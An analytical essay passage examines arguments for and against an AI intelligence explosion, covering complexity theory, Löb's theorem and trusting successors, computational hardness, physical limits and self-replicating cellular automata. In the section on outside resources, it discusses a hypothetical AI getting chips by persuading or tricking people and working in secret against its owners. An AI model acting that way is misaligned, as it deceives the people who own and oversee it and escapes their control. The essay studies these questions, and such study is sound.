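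Thorstad is right that computing power is a poor measure of intelligence. But whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. As Ord observes, the same progress in chess is linear in ratings and exponential in odds, and it is unclear which scale is more natural. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but advocates of an explosion also can't support their case just by choosing a scale on which progress looks exponential.

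Better software also raises performance. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 and carried out 11.8 billion operations per second. Yudkowsky compares it with Deep Rybka 3, a later program that reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor with about a fifth of the computing power. Figures for the gains from extra hardware alone therefore understate what an AI could gain by also improving its own design. But human programmers made those chess improvements, so the comparison doesn't show that a program could have found them.

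#### How strong a claim needs defending

Whether Thorstad is right to demand extraordinary evidence depends on how strong the claim is. In his version, intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. *rebooting the singularity*, which announces a reply written with the researcher Tom Davidson, describes the hypothesis as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. Much weaker evidence could support that claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position in between. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but describes it as credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

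Yudkowsky's own claim is closer to Thorstad's version, because it requires sustained returns. Thorstad's criticism of that version is largely fair. The evidence from hominids and computer chips makes sustained returns plausible, but it covers a limited range, and neither case involves a machine improving its own mind.

Measuring more of the curve would help, but it could not prove that an explosion was under way. In the equations above, the three kinds of growth gave 1.21, 1.22 and 1.25 at t = 2, and no real measure of intelligence is accurate enough to tell such values apart. Ord adds that even a clear trend of rising or falling returns may end or reverse, so a measurement over one range is only limited evidence about the next.

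### Luck and outside resources

A 2011 LessWrong post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, makes a different argument for diminishing returns. It compares intelligence to a searchlight looking for "unknown unknowns", discoveries that nobody knew were there to be made. If these lie further apart as knowledge advances, greater intelligence may not find the next one any sooner. Einstein was brilliant, but he also lived at a time when earlier discoveries had made his own possible. The post argues that evolution and intelligence both depend on luck to find anything really new, which a dramatic improvement in intelligence would require.

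Luck alone would not prevent an explosion. If every attempt has the same small chance of success, a machine that makes attempts a thousand times as fast will on average succeed in a thousandth of the time. The need for luck would be an obstacle only if discoveries became rare faster than the machine's attempts multiplied, which again depends on whether β is greater than λ. Many useful improvements are also not lucky finds, because engineers often know what they want to make faster or cheaper and work towards it step by step.

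One of the post's main examples is that no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone, but DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017. Its other main example is flight. No aircraft is as agile as an eagle snatching prey from a mountainside, so human designers have not simply overtaken evolution. But a Boeing 747 carries hundreds of people across oceans. Engineers did not need to beat birds at everything to build something far more powerful for their own purposes, and an AI would not need to surpass every human ability to become better than humans at AI research.

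The argument about resources is stronger. An AI that needs more or better chips has to get them from the existing economy by buying shares in manufacturers, or by persuading or tricking people. It would have to do this with the intelligence it already had, because it would need the resources before it could make the improvements. It would also have to learn many skills by interacting with the outside world, which responds slowly. The post's example is an emulated human mind that wants to become a pick-up artist with only an internet connection.

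This describes an AI working in secret against its owners. The companies that build AI today want it to improve, and they provide the hardware. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. An AI can therefore receive more resources without deception, and if its improvements earn money, its owners have a reason to provide still more.

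The supply of chips still limits the pace, since owners can withhold them and factories take years to build. An AI that needed new hardware for every improvement would wait a long time between generations, however cleverly it used the hardware it received. To improve rapidly, it would have to keep finding large improvements that ran on the machines it already had.

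## Whether mathematics or physics rules it out

The evidence about returns makes an intelligence explosion plausible but doesn't settle whether one is possible. Several writers have argued that a theorem or a physical law forbids one. The theorems are sound, but each argument also needs a premise connecting the theorem to an AI that works on itself, and that premise is usually the weak point.

### Kolmogorov complexity

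The Kolmogorov complexity of a pattern is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have very low complexity because a one-line program can print them, but no program that prints a million random digits is much shorter than the digits themselves, so their complexity is very high.

This measure can differ greatly from the ordinary meaning of "complex". In his 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky supposes that the laws of physics fit into about 500 bits. A program of that length could generate the whole universe, including every living thing. The Earth would be much more complex by this measure than the universe that contains it, because a program that printed only the Earth would also have to specify where to find it.

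A closed, deterministic system can hardly raise its own complexity. Suppose a program simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. The winner may have intricate organs that nobody designed, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher than the program's, because running the program produces it.

A machine can build a machine more complex than itself, so some people are slightly wrong to conclude that this is never possible. *Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a mailing list discussion in which Peter de Blanc showed this. His example is a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number stored in the copy. Its descendants are all different, and there are infinitely many of them. Only finitely many machines are at most as complex as the original, so at some point a machine must produce one more complex than itself.

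The increase is tiny, however. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney modelled a program that writes a better program for the same goal, which writes a better one still, and so on. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* reports Mahoney's proof that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. This is because the first program and the number n are enough to describe the nth program, and writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits. After a billion rewrites, the program could be at most about 30 bits, plus a small constant, more complex than the first.

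Mahoney's result rules out an intelligence explosion only if a much more capable program must be much more complex. Yudkowsky called this premise "blatantly false" in 2013, and self-play shows why. Suppose two copies of a chess program like AlphaZero have the same code except for the number of practice games they play against themselves, which is one for the first copy and a hundred million for the second. That number takes at most 27 bits to write. After practice, the first copy plays almost at random, while the second could beat any human. The second copy also contains millions of finely adjusted numbers that it learned from its games, but these add almost nothing to its Kolmogorov complexity, because running the short program again would recreate them.

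Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how long a program runs. This leaves out most of what matters for a self-improving AI, because a program that had to play a hundred million practice games before every move would be too slow to be useful.

#### Complexity and mathematical ability

Complexity does limit ability in one area of mathematics. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can solve it for every case. A program that solves it for all programs up to a certain size must be roughly that complex itself. A similar limit applies to the Busy Beaver numbers, each of which is the longest time that a simple machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. No system can work out these numbers for machines much more complex than itself.

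Solving the halting problem for large programs requires high complexity, but Yudkowsky points out that this doesn't mean an AI has to take in complexity from outside to get better at mathematics. High complexity isn't sufficient, since an AI that stored a large number of random bits would become much more complex without getting better at mathematics.

The limit is also extremely high. Yudkowsky doubts that even a civilisation with infinite space and time would ever agree on the Busy Beaver number for 100 states. An AI held back only by this limit could still be as capable as a civilisation that filled many galaxies.

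#### The argument returns

In 2023 a Twitter user called Anton put forward a new version of the complexity argument, which *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes at length. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly from the available information.
2. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must itself be more complex.
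3. A program can't write a program more complex than itself.
4. So a program can't write a program more intelligent than itself.

Premise 3 is nearly true, but premise 2 is false. An ideal reasoner could be quite a short program, consisting of some starting beliefs and a rule for revising them. A bad reasoner can be far more complex, because specifying all its mistakes takes a lot of information. One reader's example is predicting the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program could store a hundred measurements of the path and draw straight lines between them. Another could store only the ball's starting position and velocity and the strength of the Moon's gravity. The second program is shorter and makes better predictions.

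Another reader suggested that Anton meant programs that are already as short as possible for their level of accuracy. A more accurate program would then have to be longer. But the first version of an AI is very unlikely to be the shortest program that performs as well as it does, so it would have plenty of room to improve without becoming more complex.

#### What an isolated AI can't learn

The complexity argument also assumes that the AI is cut off from the world. Real computers receive outside data, which McCabe notes are hugely complex. He adds that a billion personal computers are probably not much more complex than one, although they can do far more work.

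Part of the argument still holds, because self-improvement can't replace observation. If someone flips a coin and hides it, neither an AI nor any successor it designs can work out how it landed without looking.

A similar limit applies to a language model that trains only on its own output. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) cites the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory that processing data can't add information about their source. There is therefore no reason to expect a model to improve by learning to reproduce what it already writes. According to the paper, self-improvement requires a process that proposes changes and judges them by some other standard. The chess program meets this requirement, since the rules of chess determine which games it has won. The paper doesn't present its argument as a general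 proof that self-improvement is impossible.

Yampolskiy also gives a short proof that doesn't use complexity. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem. If it could rewrite itself and then solve the problem, the rewriting would be part of its method, so the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore no program can rewrite itself to solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

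The proof equates being able to do something now with being able to do it after a long process of change. By that reasoning, a child could never learn to read, because a child who learned would have been able to read all along. Yudkowsky mocks this way of thinking by saying that Einstein's mother "must have been one heck of a physicist".

### The bootstrap fallacy and the complexity barrier

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, examines the objection that past attempts at self-improving programs have all stalled. The researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, proposed to study self-improvement, but over the next fifty years every program that was supposed to keep learning got stuck at a disappointingly low level. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest to succeeding. AM looked for interesting mathematical ideas, and Eurisko could also change the rules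 of thumb that guided its search, but both stopped making progress. Many researchers came to regard the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy".

These failures don't show that every possible machine would fail. Hall asks whether there is a level of ability, which he calls universality, at which a learner can improve itself without limit. The name comes from an analogy with computers: very simple machines can compute only a few things, but any machine past a certain threshold can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.

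Hall distinguishes universality from speed. He calculates that ten years of Moore's law would let a human-level AI work 1,000 times as fast as a person and read a book in one second. But that AI might still be unable to understand some ideas, no matter how long it thought about them.

One argument against universality is that animals can learn only up to a certain point. Chimpanzees, for example, will never build an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee. Another argument is that every learner has to favour some explanations over others before it sees the evidence. A strong bias of this kind makes learning faster but narrows what the learner can discover.

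Yampolskiy supports a similar point with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. The theorems would prevent an AI from searching efficiently for better designs only if it knew nothing about the problems it would face. But the real world has regular laws, and a method that exploits them can do much better than random search. Otherwise, natural selection could never have produced a brain useful in so many situations.

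Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example of universality. A single scientist may be stuck with the wrong bias for life, but a community can try many biases and keep the ones that work. Such a community has no obvious limit on what it can learn. If we can build one machine as capable as a scientist, we can build a community of them. Hall concludes that universality is possible, although the average person may fall just short of it. He also expects any takeoff to be slower than people imagine, because it would need a community of AIs as capable as research scientists.

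The bootstrap objection is supposed to apply to every possible learner, yet science is a clear example of a learner that has kept learning for centuries. Its success so far doesn't prove that scientists can go on learning forever. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require unlimited improvement, so a machine could fail Hall's test and still rise far above the human level.

#### A barrier that works in both directions

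John von Neumann thought that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, but that above it the process can become "explosive", with each machine building more complex and more capable ones. Yampolskiy quotes this alongside Good's argument as an early statement of the same idea.

Von Neumann also worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. It needs a part that can build anything from a description, and a description of the whole machine. It follows the description to build a new machine, then copies the description and puts the copy in the new one. If someone changes the description, the new machine will be different but can still reproduce. Living cells do something similar with DNA.

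If the barrier exists, the failure of AM and Eurisko shows only that they were below it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that language models may have a similar threshold. Their self-improvement would stay partial, depend on outside support or deteriorate below it, but above it they might keep improving by themselves. This hypothesis is based on an analogy with von Neumann's machines, so it can't establish whether there is a threshold or where it lies.

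Yampolskiy worries that a mind may always be too complicated for itself to understand, as a squirrel's brain is for a squirrel. As an AI becomes more complex, the intelligence it needs to understand itself might grow even faster. The AI also couldn't run a complete simulation of itself, because the simulation would take up all its memory and leave no room for the result.

But an AI doesn't need to understand all of itself at once. Engineers improve an aircraft's engine without knowing every detail of its electronics, and natural selection improved brains without any understanding of how they work. The AI can also run a successor on a separate computer and test how well it performs. Yampolskiy's worry would be serious only if the AI's parts depended on each other so much that it could neither improve them separately nor learn anything useful by testing the whole.

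### Self-reference and proof

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine can follow mechanically to prove statements. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove some true statements, including the statement that it is consistent. Some people conclude that a machine can never be truly intelligent, but this follows only if an intelligent mind can prove every mathematical truth, which no human mathematician can do.

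In 2012, the philosopher and logician Selmer Bringsjord argued against an intelligence explosion on the related ground that an ordinary computer can't turn itself into a hypercomputer. A hypercomputer is a hypothetical machine that could solve problems like the halting problem. Bringsjord's premise is true, but it rules out an intelligence explosion only if nothing short of becoming a hypercomputer counts as self-improvement. Yudkowsky rejects that definition, because a machine wouldn't have to be a hypercomputer to invent powerful technologies.

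#### The Gödel machine

Self-reference causes more trouble for an AI that changes itself only when it has a proof that the change will help. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed such an AI, called the Gödel machine. It starts with a program for its task and axioms that describe its hardware, goal, surroundings and code. Another part of the machine searches for a proof that a rewrite would serve the goal better than continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine makes the change. It can rewrite any part of its code, including the part that searches for proofs.

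The design never makes a change that its axioms show to be harmful, but it also misses every useful change that it can't prove useful. An engineer may find by experiment that a new way of training an AI works better without knowing how to prove it. Yampolskiy notes that searching through all possible programs for provable improvements would take far too much computing in practice.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, under which no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program behaves in a particular way, such as intelligently. But an AI wouldn't have to judge arbitrary programs. Yampolskiy accepts that the theorem causes no problem for programs that an AI designs for a specific purpose, because it can make them easier to check.

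#### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem, from 1955, creates a more specific difficulty. It shows that if a formal system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", the system can already prove X. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can therefore establish that its proofs of a statement are reliable only when it can already prove that statement.

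Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving, for every statement, that if the system can prove the statement, then the statement is true. Otherwise, it could prove "if this system can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed what this means for an AI that wants to build a better version of itself:

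1. The AI takes an action only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal.
2. It wants to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule, but it can't predict exactly what the successor will do.
3. So it has to prove in general that whatever the successor proves about its actions is true.
4. If the successor uses the same formal system, the AI has to prove that its own system proves only truths.
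5. By Löb's theorem, it can't do this unless its system is inconsistent.

The AI could approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is sound. But that successor would have to give its own successor a weaker system still. Each generation would be able to prove less than the last, even though it might be faster and better designed.

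LessWrong's *tiling agents* entry explains that an agent "tiles" when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. Researchers have found several ways to make this possible:

- Restrict the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them, or limiting which parts of its code an AI may rewrite.
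- Change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem.
- Give up certainty. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities. An AI that is 99 percent confident in its successor's reasoning doesn't need a proof that it is always right.

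In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) developed Armstrong's idea into the beginnings of a theory. They consider an agent that decides in advance what it would do in every possible situation, choosing the plan with the best expected result. They prove that if the agent's results depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks, it never has a positive reason to rewrite itself, because it can behave as the rewritten version would.

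Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because one enormous calculation settles everything and the agent never has to trust a later decision. A realistic AI would have to do some of its thinking as new situations arose. They prove a similar result for an agent that decides case by case, but only by assuming that its separate decisions never work against one another, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". It is still an open question how an AI could have well-founded trust in a successor whose choices it can't foresee.

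#### Testing instead of proving

Löb's theorem doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because self-improvement doesn't require a general proof that the successor's reasoning is sound. Even an AI that insists on proof could replace part of its code with a faster version that provably gives the same answers. An AI that accepts evidence from tests can make far more kinds of changes. It can build a new version and keep it if it performs better, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its own code. Natural selection and human engineers have also produced improvements without proof that they would work.

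*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with a different argument. It proves that an AI with limited resources can't in general verify from the inside that it, or a modified successor, has general intelligence, because general intelligence, as the paper defines it, includes performance on tasks the AI has never seen. But the paper allows that an AI may keep getting better on the tasks it can observe.

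Tests are less reliable than proofs. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-million chance of introducing a serious error that no test detected, an AI would have a 37 percent chance of getting through a million rewrites without one. Yampolskiy compares such errors to harmful mutations that build up over generations. An AI could keep old versions and return to one if its performance fell, but this wouldn't help if the error had also damaged its ability to notice the fall.

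Errors in the AI's goals would be especially hard to detect, because an AI with the wrong goals might score just as well on tests of ability. Yudkowsky therefore expects the builders of a "Friendly" AI to want proofs that its changes to itself are safe, and he thinks this could put them well behind less careful competitors. Löb's theorem is thus a bigger obstacle to making an intelligence explosion safe than to causing one.

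The choice of test also matters. One new version may be better at chess and another at poker, and it isn't obvious which is more intelligent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that self-improvement works best with a reliable outside check. Formal proof checkers are the strongest kind of check, and an AI's own opinion of its work is the weakest. An AI relying only on its own opinion could easily become more confident without becoming more capable.

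An AI may still be able to recognise improvements that it could not have found itself, because checking a result is often much easier than producing it. A weak chess player, for example, can tell which of two programs is stronger by letting them play each other.

### Hard problems

Computer scientists use two classes of problems, P and NP, to make the difference between solving and checking precise. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in such a time. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but very hard to find.

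A standard example is finding a round trip through a list of towns that is shorter than a given distance. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. But 20 towns allow about 60 million billion different round trips, and adding one more town multiplies the number by 20. If P differs from NP, no method can solve every case of this problem quickly.

Yampolskiy argues that some problems could then only ever be solved approximately, and that better solutions would come from more hardware rather than greater intelligence. He adds that knowing the best solution to one case of a problem doesn't generally make it easy to solve a slightly different case. An AI's current design might therefore be of little help in finding the next one.

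This would stop self-improvement only if an AI had to find perfect solutions to the hardest cases. Approximate solutions are often good enough. For example, researchers have found a round trip through 1.9 million of the world's towns that is provably within 0.05 percent of the shortest. They could never have done this by trying every route on a faster computer, so better methods must have made a large difference.

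The theory also describes the worst cases, which may be rare. *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), part of an exchange with Mahoney about self-improvement, argued that the problems people face are a tiny part of all the problems mathematicians can define. An AI that used what it knew about the real world could search far more efficiently than one prepared for any problem. It could also avoid a hard problem by changing its plans, just as a delivery company that can't find the best route might save more by moving its warehouse.

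Approximate solutions don't always help. Someone who guesses most of a secret key correctly usually still can't read the message, and for some problems finding even a fairly good approximation is as hard as finding the exact answer. If P differs from NP, a superintelligent machine might be unable to solve some of these problems. But human brains evolved under the same mathematical limits, which didn't prevent our ancestors from becoming much more intelligent.

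A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, raises the possibility that designing better machines brings diminishing returns, as chess does. If an AI's rate of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence would grow roughly as T log T over a time T, barely faster than a straight line. The post leaves open whether machine design is like this. A proof that P differs from NP wouldn't settle the question, because such a proof would concern how long the hardest cases take to solve, not how much a more intelligent designer gains over a less intelligent one.

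### Physical ceilings

Every computer needs energy, takes time to send signals and has a finite memory. Yampolskiy is right that these facts set an upper limit on the intelligence of any machine. To tell whether that limit rules out an intelligence explosion, we need to know how far below it human intelligence is.

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

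E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If each of its 100 trillion connections carries about one signal a second, each signal uses about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or roughly 70 million times Landauer's minimum.

The comparison is rough because one signal in the brain may do as much work as many erasures, and a reliable computer has to use more than the minimum energy. If each signal did the work of 1,000 erasures and each reliable erasure used 100 times the minimum energy, the brain would still use about 700 times as much energy as necessary. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information, so a computer that avoided erasing could in principle use even less.

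The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a machine can communicate. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres per second, three million times slower than light. Yudkowsky also notes that a neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover after firing, while a computer processor carries out billions of steps per second. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signal could cross a machine the size of a small country in the time a neuron takes to recover.

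Signals would take longer to cross a much larger machine. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter and several hours to cross the orbit of Neptune. A mind as large as the solar system could think quickly in each region but would combine the results slowly.

Memory is limited because a finite amount of matter and energy in a finite space can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that one kilogram of matter occupying one litre could store at most about 10³¹ bits. If each connection in a human brain stores about ten bits, the brain holds about 10¹⁵ bits.

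| Resource | Human brain | Physical limit | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per signal | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased | 70 million times, before the corrections above |
| Signal speed | 100 metres per second | 300 million metres per second | 3 million times |
| Memory | about 10¹⁵ bits | about 10³¹ bits in a kilogram | 10¹⁶ times |

Nobody could build a useful machine close to Lloyd's limit, because its matter would have to be as hot as a nuclear explosion. The figures also describe only hardware, and a machine with a million times as much memory wouldn't be a million times as intelligent. But they show that the human brain is far from the best that physics allows. Evolution had to make the brain from living cells, run it on the energy in food and fit it through the birth canal, and none of these restrictions apply to an AI in a data centre.

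Exponential growth must still end. A machine that started with as much memory as a human brain and doubled it every year would reach Lloyd's limit for one kilogram after 53 years. Using all the matter in the Earth would allow only another 82 doublings. After that, the machine would have to spread through space. Even at the speed of light, the volume it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth.

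Better software can't raise a machine's intelligence without limit if its memory is finite. Only finitely many programs fit in that memory, so for any fixed measure of intelligence, at least one of them must score highest. A machine running the best program on the best possible hardware could not improve any further by that measure.

Physical limits make unlimited growth in intelligence impossible, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require it, and a machine could far surpass human intelligence before reaching those limits. An AI might still run out of improvements it can find long before then. No known theorem or physical law determines whether that would happen just above the human level or only enormously far beyond it.

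## Whether such a process could arise from simple physical patterns

Any machine that underwent an intelligence explosion would be a physical pattern, and the rules that govern physical patterns seem unlikely to produce one. Simple rules acting on simple arrangements of matter usually produce debris, crystals or repetition, as when a dropped plate breaks, salt water dries into cubes, or a pendulum swings. None of these seems to lead toward thinking, or toward taking over its surroundings and turning them into copies of itself.

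This doubt is reasonable, but it combines four questions that need separate answers:

- Can an intelligent pattern exist at all under simple rules?
- Can one arise without a designer?
- Can it survive and spread through disorder?
- Does a pattern that spreads have to be intelligent?

Most of the work on these questions uses cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change at once, step by step, by one fixed local rule. The rules are simple enough that anyone can check whether a pattern does what its designer says.

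### The Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is the best-known cellular automaton. Each cell is either on or off and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every step:

- an on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off
- an off cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise stays off

For example, in a row of three on cells, the two end cells each have only one on neighbour, so they turn off. The middle cell has two and stays on. The cells directly above and below it each have three on neighbours, so they turn on. The row becomes a column, then a row again at the next step. Hobbyists call this pattern a blinker. Four on cells in a square, called a block, never change. A glider is a group of five on cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

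If a large area starts with half its cells on at random, it changes chaotically for a while and then settles into scattered blocks, blinkers and other small patterns, which hobbyists call ash. The doubter would expect this result.

*Conway's Game of Life*, an article on the hobbyist site ConwayLife, explains that Conway was trying to simplify von Neumann's ideas about machines that reproduce themselves. *Scientific American* introduced the game to the public in October 1970.

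### What universality shows

Conway's Game of Life can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, given enough space and time. A glider stands for 1, and a gap in a stream of gliders stands for 0. When two gliders meet in the right way, they destroy each other. So if a steady stream of gliders crosses an input stream, each input glider removes one glider from the steady stream, and each gap lets one through. The steady stream comes out with every 1 and 0 of the input reversed. Combining parts like this one gives a complete computer, and hobbyists have built working examples.

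On the first of the four questions, then, it is fairly clear that if a program on an ordinary computer could be intelligent, a large enough pattern in Life could be too, because it could run the same program. Someone might deny that any program could be intelligent, but that would be an objection to AI in general rather than to simple rules.

Universality doesn't help with the other three questions. A computer in Life could run a brilliant program without affecting a single cell outside itself, and most of the computers built so far stop working if almost any cell that is on turns off. Universality also doesn't mean that random cells will organise themselves into a computer with an interesting program. We wouldn't expect an ordinary computer loaded with random data to start thinking, although the right data would make it do so.

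Computational universality, the ability to run any program, doesn't guarantee that a pattern can copy itself. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) constructed a universal cellular automaton where self-replication is impossible. Small computing heads move along a row of cells and leave an arrow on every cell they pass. A head stops permanently if it meets another head or reaches a cell that another head has marked. A single head can run any program, but heads can't pass information to each other, so none can produce a working copy.

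Cotler and colleagues prove that a stronger kind of universality does guarantee self-copying. If an automaton can imitate every other automaton of the same dimension, cell by cell, it can contain self-copying patterns. Life has both this kind of universality and the weaker kind.

All this assumes that the grid can be as large as necessary. A finite grid of *n* cells has only 2ⁿ possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. But for a grid of 100 by 100 cells, the number of states has more than 3,000 digits, so the grid could run for a very long time before repeating.

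### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In the 1940s von Neumann began to design a pattern that could copy itself on a grid where each cell has 29 possible states. The pattern contains a long tape of cells that describes what to build, and an arm that reaches into empty space and sets cells one at a time.

The description on the tape doesn't need to include the tape itself, because in von Neumann's method, described earlier, the machine follows the description and then copies the tape cell by cell without interpreting it. If the description had to include the tape, it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever. Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

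The design also explains why a machine above his threshold of complexity can build something more complicated than itself. If someone adds a calculator to the description on the tape, the new machine will contain one and pass it on to its own offspring. A machine that can't follow arbitrary descriptions stays below the threshold, because it can make only the things it was designed to make.

Copying alone requires much less. In 1984 Christopher Langton designed a small loop that copies itself on a grid with eight states per cell, but can't run programs or build anything else. The loop still does more than spread. Cotler and colleagues contrast real replicators with red dye, which spreads through water without being an organism. They require, at minimum, a pattern of limited size that goes through some activity of its own and makes unlimited copies that do the same.

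People have also designed replicators in Life. *New Tools for Self-Construction* (2018) describes Adam Goucher's "0E0P metacell", a large pattern that behaves like a single cell of Life or of another automaton. When a new metacell should turn on, its neighbours build it in empty grid, and when a metacell turns off, it removes itself. *self replicator caught on video* (2019) shows a designed pattern copying itself in Life. A comment on that post notes that copying is easier in Life than in physics in one respect, because Life's rules can't be run backwards and so debris can vanish. Under reversible rules, which most of physics obeys, a replicator would have to put its debris somewhere.

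These designs all work in empty space, where nothing interferes with them.

### Flint's control question

Alex Flint, whose physical definition of optimisation appeared earlier, asked in 2021 what a pattern in Life could do if its surroundings were not empty. He imagined a grid of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. A designer chooses the state of every cell in one corner, a square of 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ cells. All the other cells start in random states that the designer doesn't know. The designer's goal is for the whole grid to look like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps. Flint's control question is whether any starting pattern in the corner could make this happen.

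The designer controls only one part in 10²⁰ of the area, so the pattern would have to expand enormously. There is plenty of time for this, since an influence travelling at the maximum speed of one cell per step could cross the grid about 10³⁰ times.

After comments from others, Flint refined the question to exclude three uninteresting ways of failing:

- Some arrangements can never appear in Life except as a starting state, because no earlier state leads to them. The grid therefore only has to resemble the face, not match it exactly.
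- The designer has far fewer possible corners to choose from than there are possible final grids, so most final grids are out of reach. The target therefore has to be simple to describe, as a smiley face is, in the sense of having low Kolmogorov complexity.
- The random area might contain a rival. Suppose the far corner holds the same pattern turned through 180 degrees, and everything between is empty. The grid then looks the same after half a turn and must stay that way forever, but a smiley face upside down is not the same face. The pattern therefore only has to succeed for most random surroundings, and Flint suggested 99 percent.

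The last change makes very little difference, because the chance that the far corner contains an exact rival is one in 2^(10⁴⁰).

Flint thought one plausible way to succeed would be to build an AI in the corner. The AI would sense its surroundings, work out what to do, and expand while it drew the face. He also proposed the "AI hypothesis", that any pattern which comes to control a region much larger than the one it started in does so by perceiving, thinking and acting in ways we would recognise as AI-like. An exploding star doesn't count as controlling a region, because it can't arrange matter into whatever simple shape someone might choose.

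#### Could the pattern survive?

The task is very hard partly because machines in Life are fragile. A single stray glider can wreck one that took years to design, and the random area would send out a great many gliders before it settled down. Patterns called eaters can absorb gliders, but only those that arrive from the right direction.

The other is the speed of signals. Animals can see a falling rock because light reaches them long before the rock does. In Life, nothing can travel through empty space faster than one cell every two steps, and some common, simple patterns move at this speed, so a warning about one of them would arrive no earlier than the pattern.

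Waiting would help with both problems. The designer could surround the machine with empty space and let the random area turn to ash, which mostly stays where it is. But the machine would still have to remove the ash, and touching it can set off new explosions that send gliders back.

Intelligence could still spread in our universe even if it failed to in the Game of Life. The Game of Life has no fast signals like light and no materials that survive a knock. Our universe also didn't begin in complete disorder. The Sun is much hotter than the surrounding space, and living things depend on that difference for their energy.

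#### Would it have to be intelligent?

The strongest challenge to the AI hypothesis is that ash, though random in detail, is made of the same few kinds of objects everywhere, in about the same proportions. If a method can clear one patch, it should usually clear the next. Finding that method might take a very clever designer, but a machine could then repeat it without understanding anything. It would clear a patch, copy itself, and leave some cells turned on wherever its position fell inside the lines of the face.

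Such a machine would still respond to its surroundings. One hobbyist proposed a machine that sends a small disturbance to each place where it is due to build. If the place is empty, a glider comes back at the expected time. If no glider returns, the machine goes back to clearing. This machine counts as an optimising system under Flint's definition, as does a thermostat. But the machine would not be intelligent in Yudkowsky's sense, because it could do only one job in one kind of environment.

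Even simpler patterns can take over a grid. In the cyclic cellular automaton, the colours form a cycle, and a cell changes to the next colour if one of its neighbours already has it. From a random start, spirals appear and spread until they cover the grid. They can't produce a smiley face, so they aren't counterexamples to Flint's hypothesis as he stated it, but they show that a pattern can spread through disorder without intelligence.

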